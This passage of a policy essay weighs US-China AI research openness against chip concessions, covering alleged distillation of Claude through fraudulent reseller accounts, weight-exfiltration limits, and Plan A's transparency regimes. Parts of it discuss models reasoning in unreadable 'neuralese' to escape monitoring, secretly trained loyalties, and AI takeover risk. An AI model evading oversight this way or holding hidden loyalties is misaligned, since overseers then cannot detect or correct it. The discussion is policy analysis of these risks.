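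Chinese commentators reject this framing. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely used way of compressing models and accuses Anthropic of kicking away the ladder. His description of distillation is accurate, but it doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

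Lohn says it is also uncertain whether American statutes on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation by a rival. A bill introduced in the Senate in April might clarify this, though Lohn doubts that it is as strong as its title suggests. Unlike Ding's theft, distillation remains an allegation and may not be a crime.

Distillation is also hard to stop. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs go through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent their own customers' live conversations through Claude and kept the answers as training data. This traffic would look much like normal use. A lab can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over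 sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to prevent than direct attacks.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April to share information about distillation. The White House has promised to share intelligence with them, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The September advisory also suggests subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. That might work, but a company that misidentifies a paying customer as a distiller will give that customer worse answers.

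### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release gives everyone the model's abilities on the same day, but it doesn't include the training data, and it reveals only as much of the training recipe as the developer chooses to describe. At present, abilities spread this way mainly from China to America. Lohn says US companies have lost the lead in open models, and that even major American firms use Chinese ones because they can run these models on their own servers without sending sensitive data to an AI company.

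### Does leakage make openness cheap?

Some people conclude that the US would give up very little by publishing its research. They argue that if China will get the secrets anyway, the US might as well hand them over in exchange for something, such as inspections or a limit on Chinese compute. This can be called the discount argument, because its proponents discount the value of American secrets by the share that would leak.

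Suppose that secrecy would keep China 12 months behind if nothing leaked, and that leaks cut this lag to three and a half months. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, publishing everything would multiply China's effective compute by 2.8 without leaks, but by only about 1.35 with them. In this example, leaks have already removed most of what the US would lose by publishing.

That is a good argument, but a negotiator can easily count the leaks twice. Chinese models are about seven months behind even after the spying, hiring and distillation of recent years. Any value calculated from that lag, including the range of 1.2 to 1.4 suggested earlier, already accounts for leaks. A further discount would make sense only if the negotiator expected leaks to get worse or had started from another figure, such as the cost of the research.

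Leaks also reduce the value of publication to China, from 2.8 to 1.35 in the example, just as they reduce America's loss from it. A country that already gets most of the secrets without a deal will not offer much for the rest. China would gain speed and completeness, getting this month's methods instead of last winter's, with the failed experiments included. It would also spend less on resellers and duplicated work. These benefits are real, but probably not enough on their own to win a large concession on chips.

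China also could not easily offer a promise to stop spying as its side of the bargain. The US would struggle to check it, and the 2015 US-China cyber agreement is not an encouraging precedent.

Another weakness is that distillation, by far the largest documented leak, carries abilities, whereas a research deal would sell methods. Chinese labs that have trained on 151 million answers from Claude may still want to know how Anthropic trained the model. China might therefore offer more for research, and the US would be giving up more than the distillation figures suggest. It is less clear how much China wants the methods. In Lohn's view, Chinese companies are competing mainly to spread cheap models that are good enough for most uses, and distillation may be all they need for that.

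Leaks are also partial and late. On SCSP's chart of Epoch Capabilities Index scores, the best American model led the best Chinese one by roughly 26 points in September 2023. The gap had shrunk to about three points when R1 came out in January 2025, but it was back to about nine by that November, even though the leaks presumably continued. More recently, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158, while Claude Fable 5, which American agencies say it learned from, scored 163. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found only one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos models, so most of the copying was of weaker models.

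Publication would also reach more people. A secret that leaks to Alibaba has not leaked to Russia, or even necessarily to DeepSeek, whereas a published paper is available to every government and company. This difference in reach is large for methods but smaller for abilities, because Chinese labs so often release their weights and pass on what they have copied.

Finally, the US can't take back what it publishes. It can't take back stolen secrets either, so this objection applies only to research that hasn't leaked, which includes everything American labs will discover from now on. If the labs get better at keeping secrets, the lag that comes from secrets could grow from three and a half months towards the 12 in the example, and publication would then give away far more than it does today. A government that commits to staying open gives up the chance of that longer lag. The discount argument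 omits this because it is based on the present rate of leakage.

### Securing the secrets first

Paul Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same leaks. He thinks labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure both their weights and their research secrets. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself when Patel interviewed him in November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

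The reason is mainly safety. On the present course, Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, and a risk of AI takeover in that time closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. A lab that saw its models going wrong would want to slow down. But if it had built something very powerful and delayed using it, there is a good chance that somebody would steal the system or the techniques for building it, and China could then carry on from where the Americans had stopped. Without good security, the lab would therefore feel that it had to continue.

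*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, gives the fullest account of what such security would involve. It defines five levels. A lab at the first level can keep out amateurs. At the third it can withstand criminal gangs and malicious insiders, and at the fifth it can withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND advises labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, guard against insiders, and pay outsiders to attack the defences. The highest level would also require physical limits on how much data can leave, hardware that lets people use a model without being able to read its weights, and isolated networks for training and research.

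These measures protect weights better than research secrets. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte or more. If the only connection to the outside let through 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to copy the model out. Ding's 2,000 pages, as plain text, would take about a minute over the same connection. An important idea might fit on one page, or a researcher could remember it and take it to another job. To protect research as well as weights, labs would have to divide up knowledge among their staff, vet them more thoroughly and perhaps restrict where they work next. These steps would slow down research and drive some people away.

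Little is forcing labs to do this, either. Lohn calls the security requirements in California's and New York's AI laws generic, and says the federal agency that might set stricter ones is understaffed. He wants mandatory standards, and thinks Congress should ask AI companies to show that they can protect their technology before it gives them more help with energy, finance or regulation.

Christiano's pause would also have a drawback. If American labs stopped improving their algorithms for six months and Chinese labs did not, most of the American lead in methods might disappear. The loss would probably be smaller, because better security would force Chinese labs to discover more for themselves, and the American lead in compute would remain. Someone who believes Christiano's estimates will think this loss is well worth accepting for a lower risk of takeover, but someone who expects superintelligence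 in 2040 may disagree.

His argument is strongest against publishing early, before either country can check what the other is doing with its chips. Open research would then give everybody the techniques for building dangerous systems, and nobody could tell who was using them. The argument is weaker against Plan A, which keeps weights secure throughout and opens research only after inspectors have been counting chips for about a year. If the inspectors can reliably find any large training run, a lab that slows down has less to fear from a rival who knows its methods.

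The two approaches could also be combined, with American labs securing their secrets now and the government deciding later whether to open them as part of a deal. That would strengthen the US bargaining position, because China would no longer be getting so much of the research without a deal.

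## How much research to open, and to whom

A government that has secured its labs' research still has to decide how much of it to show, and to whom. Plan A compares four regimes, from publishing nearly everything to stopping large-scale research. All four are designed to let each government check how the other uses its compute, prevent foreign spies from stealing model weights, and let the public go on using advanced models.

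### The four regimes

The most open is total research transparency, which keeps back only the weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive material.

Under filtered transparency, the researchers and their machines are inside a guarded site. Auditors from both countries work there and see enough to check that everyone is keeping the agreement. The public gets reports that both sides have approved and partly redacted. But the researchers sometimes go home, and they take what they remember with them.

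Algorithmic security is meant to stop that. Researchers and auditors live on the site and can't leave or send messages. Someone could hide stolen data in the wording of even an ordinary report, so almost nothing comes out except finished models. As a result, the governments have to trust auditors they can hardly talk to.

The last regime bans research that needs a lot of compute. Inspectors visit data centres and count chips, but don't need to see any code. Plan A's scenario includes about six months of such a ban in 2029, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to kill everyone, has proposed a similar one.

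| Regime | Who sees methods and experiments | Weights | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Secured, even from researchers | Nearly every new method, at once |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on the site; the public reads redacted reports | Secured | What its auditors see and what people remember |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave | Secured | Very little, unless someone smuggles it out |
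| Ban on compute-intensive research | Nobody runs large experiments | No new ones | Where the chips are, but nothing about methods |

Customers can use the models under all four regimes, so a rival could still try distillation.

### Inside the preferred design

The authors prefer total research transparency, and their design for it separates running models from making them. Inference data centres run approved models for customers. Anyone can send any request, but only verified answers from the model can come out. Research data centres host training runs and experiments. AI systems that do AI research must also run there, under tighter controls, because they could set off runaway AI improvement. Companies would still own and operate these centres, on shared campuses where both governments have auditors and monitoring devices.

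A research centre's records go into three databases. An opaque internal database holds the models' weights, their activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), and some of the training data and settings. No human can look at it directly. A transparent internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People outside the site can't browse it, but they can ask for anything in it, and the answers go into a transparent public database. The public database also logs what researchers do with the machines. Outsiders can buy compute at the site, for example to run experiments on a half-trained model.

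The proposal would cap the data leaving a research centre at about one megabyte a second, to prevent users from taking out the model weights. Users would bid for this bandwidth in a continuous auction, and the public would get a free copy of whatever users took out.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model, with a trillion parameters at one byte each, would take about 12 days to transfer out. At two bytes per parameter, it would take 23 days, and a model with ten times as many parameters would take almost eight months. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of decades would require a file of more than 600 terabytes. Future models may get closer to that size. If training compute grew 10,000-fold by 2040 and developers split the growth evenly between larger models and more data, the successor to today's two-terabyte model would be 200 terabytes and take about six years to transfer out.

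Twelve days is not long, so the cap is not enough without the auction and the public log. A thief who bought the entire allowance for 12 days would be conspicuous. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of the traffic would need about three years to send one terabyte, and by then the model would probably be out of date. But nobody knows how much data a clever thief could hide. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan asked for a numerical limit on hidden data, like the limits the plan gives for checks on compute.

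The cap doesn't slow the spread of ideas, because a day's allowance is 86 gigabytes, enough for the text of tens of thousands of books. This is deliberate, since the plan is for almost all algorithms to reach the public immediately.

The cap also can't protect weights once they leave the research centres. Finished models must be sent to the inference data centres over a much faster connection, and those centres must send out a lot of data to serve their customers. If a million customers each received 100 tokens a second, the total would be roughly 400 megabytes a second, enough to carry a terabyte in about 40 minutes. The weights are safe there only if the checks on outgoing answers work.

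Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that customers' conversations would mostly stay private. But the plan requires logs when customers use AI for dangerous work, such as building robots or chips or studying engineered pathogens. Guards would carry those logs to the research centres for safety researchers to study. One critic of the AI Futures Project says the plan offers little privacy. According to the critic, only 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide could run with a full guarantee that nobody keeps a record, while 100 billion would run without that guarantee.

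### How much would leak

The authors guess that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. They worry most about leakage to covert projects, meaning secret programmes a government might run on hidden chips. They call the numbers very rough, and say they aren't security experts and would like forecasts from people who are.

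The estimates depend largely on what progress consists of. A new architecture is easy to publish and fairly easy to memorise, but a huge training dataset is neither, and much of the data would stay in the opaque database. So under the 67 percent estimate, about a third of progress would not spread even if labs published nearly all their research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most so-called algorithmic progress may be better data. In that case 67 percent could be too high, although a good recipe for preparing data leaks as easily as an architecture.

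The guess for leakage under filtered transparency is surprisingly high. Fences, auditors and redaction would reduce leakage by only 20 percentage points, mainly because people can remember algorithms and go home. Preventing researchers from leaving would reduce leakage more than redacting the reports, but few good researchers would agree to it.

If algorithms become 2.8 times as compute-efficient each year, the rate Ho and colleagues found, the open projects would be 172 times as efficient after five years as at the start. If the percentages apply to growth on a logarithmic scale, leaks alone would make a covert project about 31 times as efficient as at the start under total research transparency, 11 times under filtered transparency and twice under algorithmic security.

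The pace of research matters as much as the share that leaks. If total research transparency halved the speed of progress, again on a logarithmic scale, the covert project would gain less than sixfold in five years, about half of what it would gain under filtered transparency at full speed. The two policies break even if total transparency slows research by 30 percent, since 70 percent of 67 is 47. Regulators could also slow research under filtered transparency, so total transparency breaks even on leaks only if it slows research by a further 30 percent.

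### The case for publishing

The authors accept the extra leaks because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Under Plan A, regulators have to judge safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to build or run. If research stays secret, almost all the experts who know enough to criticise a safety case will work for the regulated companies. Regulators could show the evidence privately to academics and rival companies. This would help because companies like to expose each other's recklessness, but they also share an interest in light rules for the industry. Publication would let anyone look for mistakes, and would give courts evidence to consider when a company says that a regulator is treating it unfairly.

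Some practical experience supports this argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently reported on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a METR employee describes the work in Planned Obsolescence. METR had to explain in advance how each question related to misalignment, so it couldn't just ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the evidence, and when more people saw it, they raised many points the group had missed. A friend of the employee compared the process to inspecting a building's security by asking about unlocked doors instead of requesting the blueprints.

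This is good evidence against voluntary audits in which companies choose the redactions, but weaker evidence against filtered transparency, where the auditors would work on site with the backing of two governments. Still, METR's small group missed things that a larger one noticed quickly, and a team of treaty auditors might also miss things.

Openness would also give companies less reason to race. Most leading models now reason in text that people can read, which makes it easier to catch them planning something bad. A company might gain an edge by letting its models reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that humans can't read. If it had to publish the method, rivals would have it immediately, so the company would gain very little from making its models harder to monitor. Under filtered transparency, it could still hope to keep the advantage, so it would have a motive to persuade its auditors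 that neuralese was safe.

The authors also worry about hidden loyalties. A company or government could train a model to secretly favour its own interests, then use it in ministries and armies. If every step of training were public, outsiders could find the evidence. Kokotajlo compares such public records to the ingredient label on food. Filtered transparency relies on auditors, who may be too busy to notice the bias or may share it. Publication also makes it harder to cheat on other rules, because a cheat can't predict what thousands of outsiders using AI will look for in the logs.

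The authors admit that the plan has problems besides leakage. Leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose it. Companies might also do less of the safety research that makes them look bad, such as tests that catch a model lying, if they couldn't keep the results private. That would weaken the scrutiny that openness is supposed to provide, so regulators would probably have to require such tests.

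### Should dangerous methods stay secret?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues for nearly the opposite policy. The commenter thinks that if researchers can talk freely, one of them will probably find and publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence can run on modest hardware. Counting chips in giant data centres would then achieve very little. The commenter wants to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance and make spreading it a serious crime, as the US has done with radar and nuclear weapons. Under this proposal, Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American labs, and Americans in Chinese ones.

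Another participant points out that both governments would learn of the superefficient algorithm, and either could then run it in secret. Secrecy would keep the method from terrorists and small companies, but not from the two parties most able to use it. The first commenter largely concedes this, putting the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent even if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm, but sees delay as the benefit of secrecy. A Plan A author replies that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks, but is open to the stricter version if there is enough political will.

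The danger of publishing depends on whether such an algorithm exists. Another commenter thinks it unlikely because about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found a similar share in small experiments. But that finding is about past discoveries, and a single exception would be enough to make publication dangerous.

A participant in *AI 2040 Plan A*, an online discussion of the scenario, suggests that published methods could also make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. The scenario's arrangements for securing weights can't prevent this, because those weights are already on thousands of computers. Because publication is irreversible, another participant would prefer a plan that is easier to change. This seems to me the best argument for starting with less than full publication.

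### Would openness speed everyone up?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, which a developer can choose separately. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good for both present and future generations. He was more doubtful about openness in code and science, because it could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived. A developer with a long lead can spend some time on safety and stay ahead, but one with a rival right behind it may lose the race if it uses any safety method that causes a delay.

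When Bostrom considered whether openness speeds up research, he distinguished one lab's decision to publish from a rule that makes everyone publish. A lab that publishes voluntarily probably speeds up progress, because others can build on its work. A rule like Plan A's has an uncertain effect. It spreads ideas and reduces duplicated work, but it also makes new ideas less profitable, so companies may spend less on research.

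Inventors can still profit from research they share. Copying takes time, so an inventor still has a head start. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and companies that allow it can hire better people. An inventor may also own an asset that the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company does when it finds a better way to extract its own ore. In AI, that asset is compute. A company with a million chips gains more from a better training method than a company with ten thousand, even if both can read about it for free. American companies own most of the chips, so they would have more reason to keep doing research than the argument about incentives suggests.

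History supports the view that openness speeds up AI progress. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement notes that Google published the Transformer, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then built their businesses on it. Another commenter reports that Plan A co-author Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, not transparency.

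Plan A would therefore limit the pace of new algorithms directly and rely on larger training runs. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't. In the scenario, the covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the legitimate projects have around 100 million for research alone. With a two-hundredth of the compute, the covert project can't do much with a method published last month. The paper calls lower spending on algorithms "a feature, not a bug", and proposes directing the remaining spending towards methods that need large clusters or special hardware.

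I doubt regulators could do this as well as the authors hope. One commenter imagines an Indian company publishing too little detail about a new dataset, while an overstretched American agency takes months to react and competitors copy the technique. The commenter doubts such a system could slow progress more than twofold. By the earlier arithmetic, even a twofold slowdown would more than offset the extra leaks, unless filtered transparency would have achieved the same slowdown.

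The scenario includes a harder case, in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let models learn on the job. The world notices at once, experts argue in public, and both countries ban it after a heated argument between their presidents. Publishing the results serves as a warning, but it also lets every covert project learn which research is promising. A critic of the AI Futures Project who likes the openness complains that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes beyond bargaining and threats. One of the plan's authors replies that even unstructured bargaining would be a big improvement on the present if the research were public.

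Banned methods would also accumulate. Forethought points out that companies could still research and publish techniques that the Consortium then forbade, so a country that broke the agreement could use all of them almost immediately. Many more companies and countries would have the knowledge to join the race. Bostrom's worry about close competition would then apply again, because the rules that made such competition harmless would be gone.

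Some people don't think public scrutiny would produce the right answers. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects humans working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. Soares prefers a shutdown, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to choose one. But covert research could continue during a ban while everyone else stopped. One Plan A author imagines a hidden project improving its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold during a long ban.

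### Matching the regime to the exchange

If the US opens its research so that China will accept a lasting American lead in compute, total research transparency gives China the most. For as long as the deal lasted, Chinese labs would get methods they could use, along with the failed experiments. But everyone else would get them too, and China would have to publish its own discoveries. The more regulators steer research towards methods that need huge clusters, the less a covert project can use it. That makes openness safer, but it also makes the research less valuable to a country with few chips, which weakens China's incentive to accept the deal.

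Filtered transparency is a poor fit for that trade. Chinese auditors would see American methods to check them, and Beijing is unlikely to give up much for whatever its auditors can remember. It fits much better if the US concedes chips in return for seeing Chinese research, because American officials need to know what Chinese labs are doing with the chips but don't need that information to be public. However, American labs would presumably have to admit Chinese auditors too, and the authors guess that nearly half of new algorithmic progress would still get out.

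Algorithmic security and a ban transfer almost no research, so neither gives the US much to offer in trade. They suit an agreement in which each side mainly wants the other to stop or slow down. Any compute concession would have to be justified separately.

The two governments could also decide what to publish by subject. They could publish safety tests and the values that developers train into their models, while keeping methods that save compute inside the guarded sites. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) describes a modest version for companies and their own governments. A company would report the dates of a training run, its expected compute and capabilities, and the tests it planned. It might tell the public only that its security was adequate, but tell the government which security level it had reached and how.

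This would preserve more of the American lead than full publication would, and still give outsiders something to examine. It would be hardest to apply to new architectures, because the safety case has to explain how the architecture works, which may be the secret a rival wants.

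## Which chip and compute concessions could be offered

In exchange for open AI research, Washington could offer compute, mostly through relief from the export controls it has built up since 2022. It has already tried selling some of that relief, and Beijing turned most of it down in 2026.

### The controls since 2022

For decades the US and its allies treated export controls purely as a security measure. They adjusted the controls when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, but according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, they never used them as bargaining chips. The Biden administration began to move away from this approach in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the machines that make them, hoping to slow China's development of advanced AI.

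Under the first US export controls, developers could make up for weaker chips by using many of them, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* points out. The rules also relied too much on limiting how fast chips exchange data, a figure that manufacturers could understate or let customers adjust after the sale. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the controls aimed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres (smaller is more advanced). The US updated the rules that October and again in December 2024. The second update blacklisted another 140 organisations. It also exempted countries with matching controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes.

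In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule.

### Selling the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to be weak enough to sell to China legally. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China anyway in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and few sales followed.

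This is the closest the two governments have come to trading chips for something else. Washington did get magnets that summer, but in October China announced much wider controls on rare earths and suspended them only after Trump and Xi met. Sehgal and Harrison (2025) note in *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* that the resulting truce did not change the chip controls. Within days Trump signalled that he would allow limited Nvidia sales to China, and then reversed course.

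On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) from FDD, a think tank that favours tighter controls. FDD called the arrangement "pay-to-play" and warned that it set a bad precedent for future negotiations. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

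Beijing held up deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. The first chips arrived in August, under individual import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

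By November several big Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington had already made its concession by letting the chips be shipped there. The 600,000 figure may be too high, or may include chips that nobody has paid for, because Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below the market price.

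On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) adds in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia has left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

### What Washington asked for

In return for allowing H200 sales to China, Washington asked for money, which it collected through a tariff on chips passing through the US on their way from Taiwan. If the tariff applied to the full price, one quarter's sales brought in about $600 million. Security conditions also applied to Nvidia and its customers, but the published terms did not require the Chinese government to admit inspectors, limit its developers or show anybody their research.

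The episode therefore can't show whether Beijing would trade openness for chips, because Washington never asked for that trade, but it does give some indication of how much Beijing wants the chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, with more memory. Adding 600,000 H200s to China's estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents would multiply its compute by 1.35, within the range of 1.2 to 1.4 suggested earlier for the value of all of America's algorithmic secrets. Beijing turned down, or at least postponed, a gain as large as full disclosure of those secrets might bring.

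Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Chinese companies see it differently. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. An American negotiator will be dealing with the government, so they should not judge how much Beijing wants chips by what Chinese companies would buy.

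### The November rule on rented compute

Until last month, US controls covered the sale of chips but generally not their rental. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* observed that Washington was sending mixed signals, since the administration reopened H200 sales in the same month as the vote.

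The administration eventually acted without the Senate, and new rules took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote them. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 counts for just under 16,000 units, so about 760 H200s would reach the threshold.

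Data centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new restrictions could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, Technopolis News reports.

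As a result, Washington can now offer something it could not offer in October. If most of the licensed H200s have to stay outside the mainland, Beijing evidently objects less to its companies using American chips abroad than to importing them. The new rule restricts that use abroad, so China may now value permission to rent the chips more than permission to buy them.

### The menu

| Concession | When China would benefit | Could the US withdraw it? |
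|---|---|---|
| Sales of a chip generation | Within months | Future shipments only |
| Chip-making machines | After several years | Hardly, though suppliers can stop servicing them |
| Rented compute | Within days or weeks | Yes, almost at once |
| Equal caps on total or research compute | Once inspectors can check them | Yes, and idle chips could quickly return to research |
| An accepted ratio | When the gap would otherwise have widened | Yes, but a new gap takes time to build |
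| Slower American building | Over one to three years | Yes, but the lost time is gone |

Chip sales are easy to adjust from year to year. China also has plenty of cheap energy, so it can make good use of older chips that need more electricity for the same work. The main drawback for the US is that China can keep using the chips for years after the US decides to stop selling them.

Chipmaking machines would be worth far more to Beijing in the long run, because they would let China make its own chips. The most advanced ones, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, come only from the Dutch company ASML. Selling them would probably end American leverage for good, and Washington couldn't promise them without the Dutch government's agreement. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities, would be a smaller concession. China can't yet produce it at scale, so imports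 would let Huawei finish more of its own chips. The sellers could still limit China's production by stopping supplies, because each new chip needs its own memory. Beijing might prefer memory to H200s, since it would help Huawei instead of competing with its chips.

Renting compute to China would require the smallest commitment. The provider can limit access by the hour, see roughly how much each customer uses, and cut off service in a crisis. This makes rented compute safe for the US to offer but risky for China to depend on. Washington could also offer access to finished models. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

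The effect of a cap depends on what it covers. Suppose the US has 70 units of compute and China has 10, and each uses half for research. If both agreed to use no more than 5 units for research, China would lose nothing, while American research would shrink from 35 units to 5. This would give China parity in developing AI, but the US could still run models for customers on its other 65 units, 13 times China's 5. An equal cap on total compute would take away most of that economic advantage too.

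A cap on research is harder to check, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. It also leaves a country with a lot of compute that it could turn back to research if the deal collapsed. Tom Davidson calls this compute "dry tinder" in his criticism of Plan A. As one answer, *Additional research for Plan A* suggests exploring limits on AI that apply mainly to compute rather than algorithms. Such limits would also be easier to enforce.

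Plan A would put new chips under joint control. Factories would ship only to licensed customers and admit auditors from both countries, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Governments would also auction permits for new compute and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*.

NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, objects that counting and capping suits weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over chips, factories and talent. This is a good reason not to cap total compute, which hospitals and manufacturers will also need, but a weaker one not to cap research. NIPP also argues that China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. This assumes that China would not be under the same cap, or would evade it.

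The US and China could agree to hold the ratio of their computing power at its present level, about seven to one in favor of the US. The US lead is growing, however, and Anthropic cites a study's projection of roughly eleven to one if the US tightens its controls. China probably couldn't maintain the present ratio without American chips or smuggled ones, so the agreement would mean little unless the US also promised to supply the difference. With that promise, it would be a serious concession. China would be sure of not falling further behind, and the US would know that China was not about to catch up.

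The US could also reduce its compute lead by building more slowly, without sending China any chips. If both countries' compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a seven-to-one US lead would stay the same. If the US instead limited itself to doubling each year, the lead would fall to 5.6 to 1 after one year and 3.6 to 1 after three. This assumes that China's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, which may not be possible. The US could later drop its promise, but making up the lost growth would take a year or more because it would need new data centres, power supplies and chip orders.

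### How long the lever will last

China's own chips are a long way from replacing American ones. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites public reports that SMIC made about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and would make around 300,000 in 2025, plus 100,000 of the newer 910C. If Reuters is right about Hong Kong, the chips waiting there exceed that year's production by half, and they are better chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Huawei's output rises, because Nvidia's is growing so fast.

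Most of the bottlenecks in chip production are outside the United States and China. According to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies, the largest of them South Korean, dominate high-bandwidth memory. Japan supplies essential chipmaking machines. The United States therefore has strong leverage but doesn't fully control it. If the Netherlands or Japan decided to sell China more of these machines, Washington would have less to offer. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which Fudan University describes as an attempt to align allied controls on such equipment.

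Smuggling also weakens US leverage, because Beijing has less reason to make concessions for a licence when its companies can get the chips without one. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in slightly more computing power than the stock in Hong Kong would provide. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

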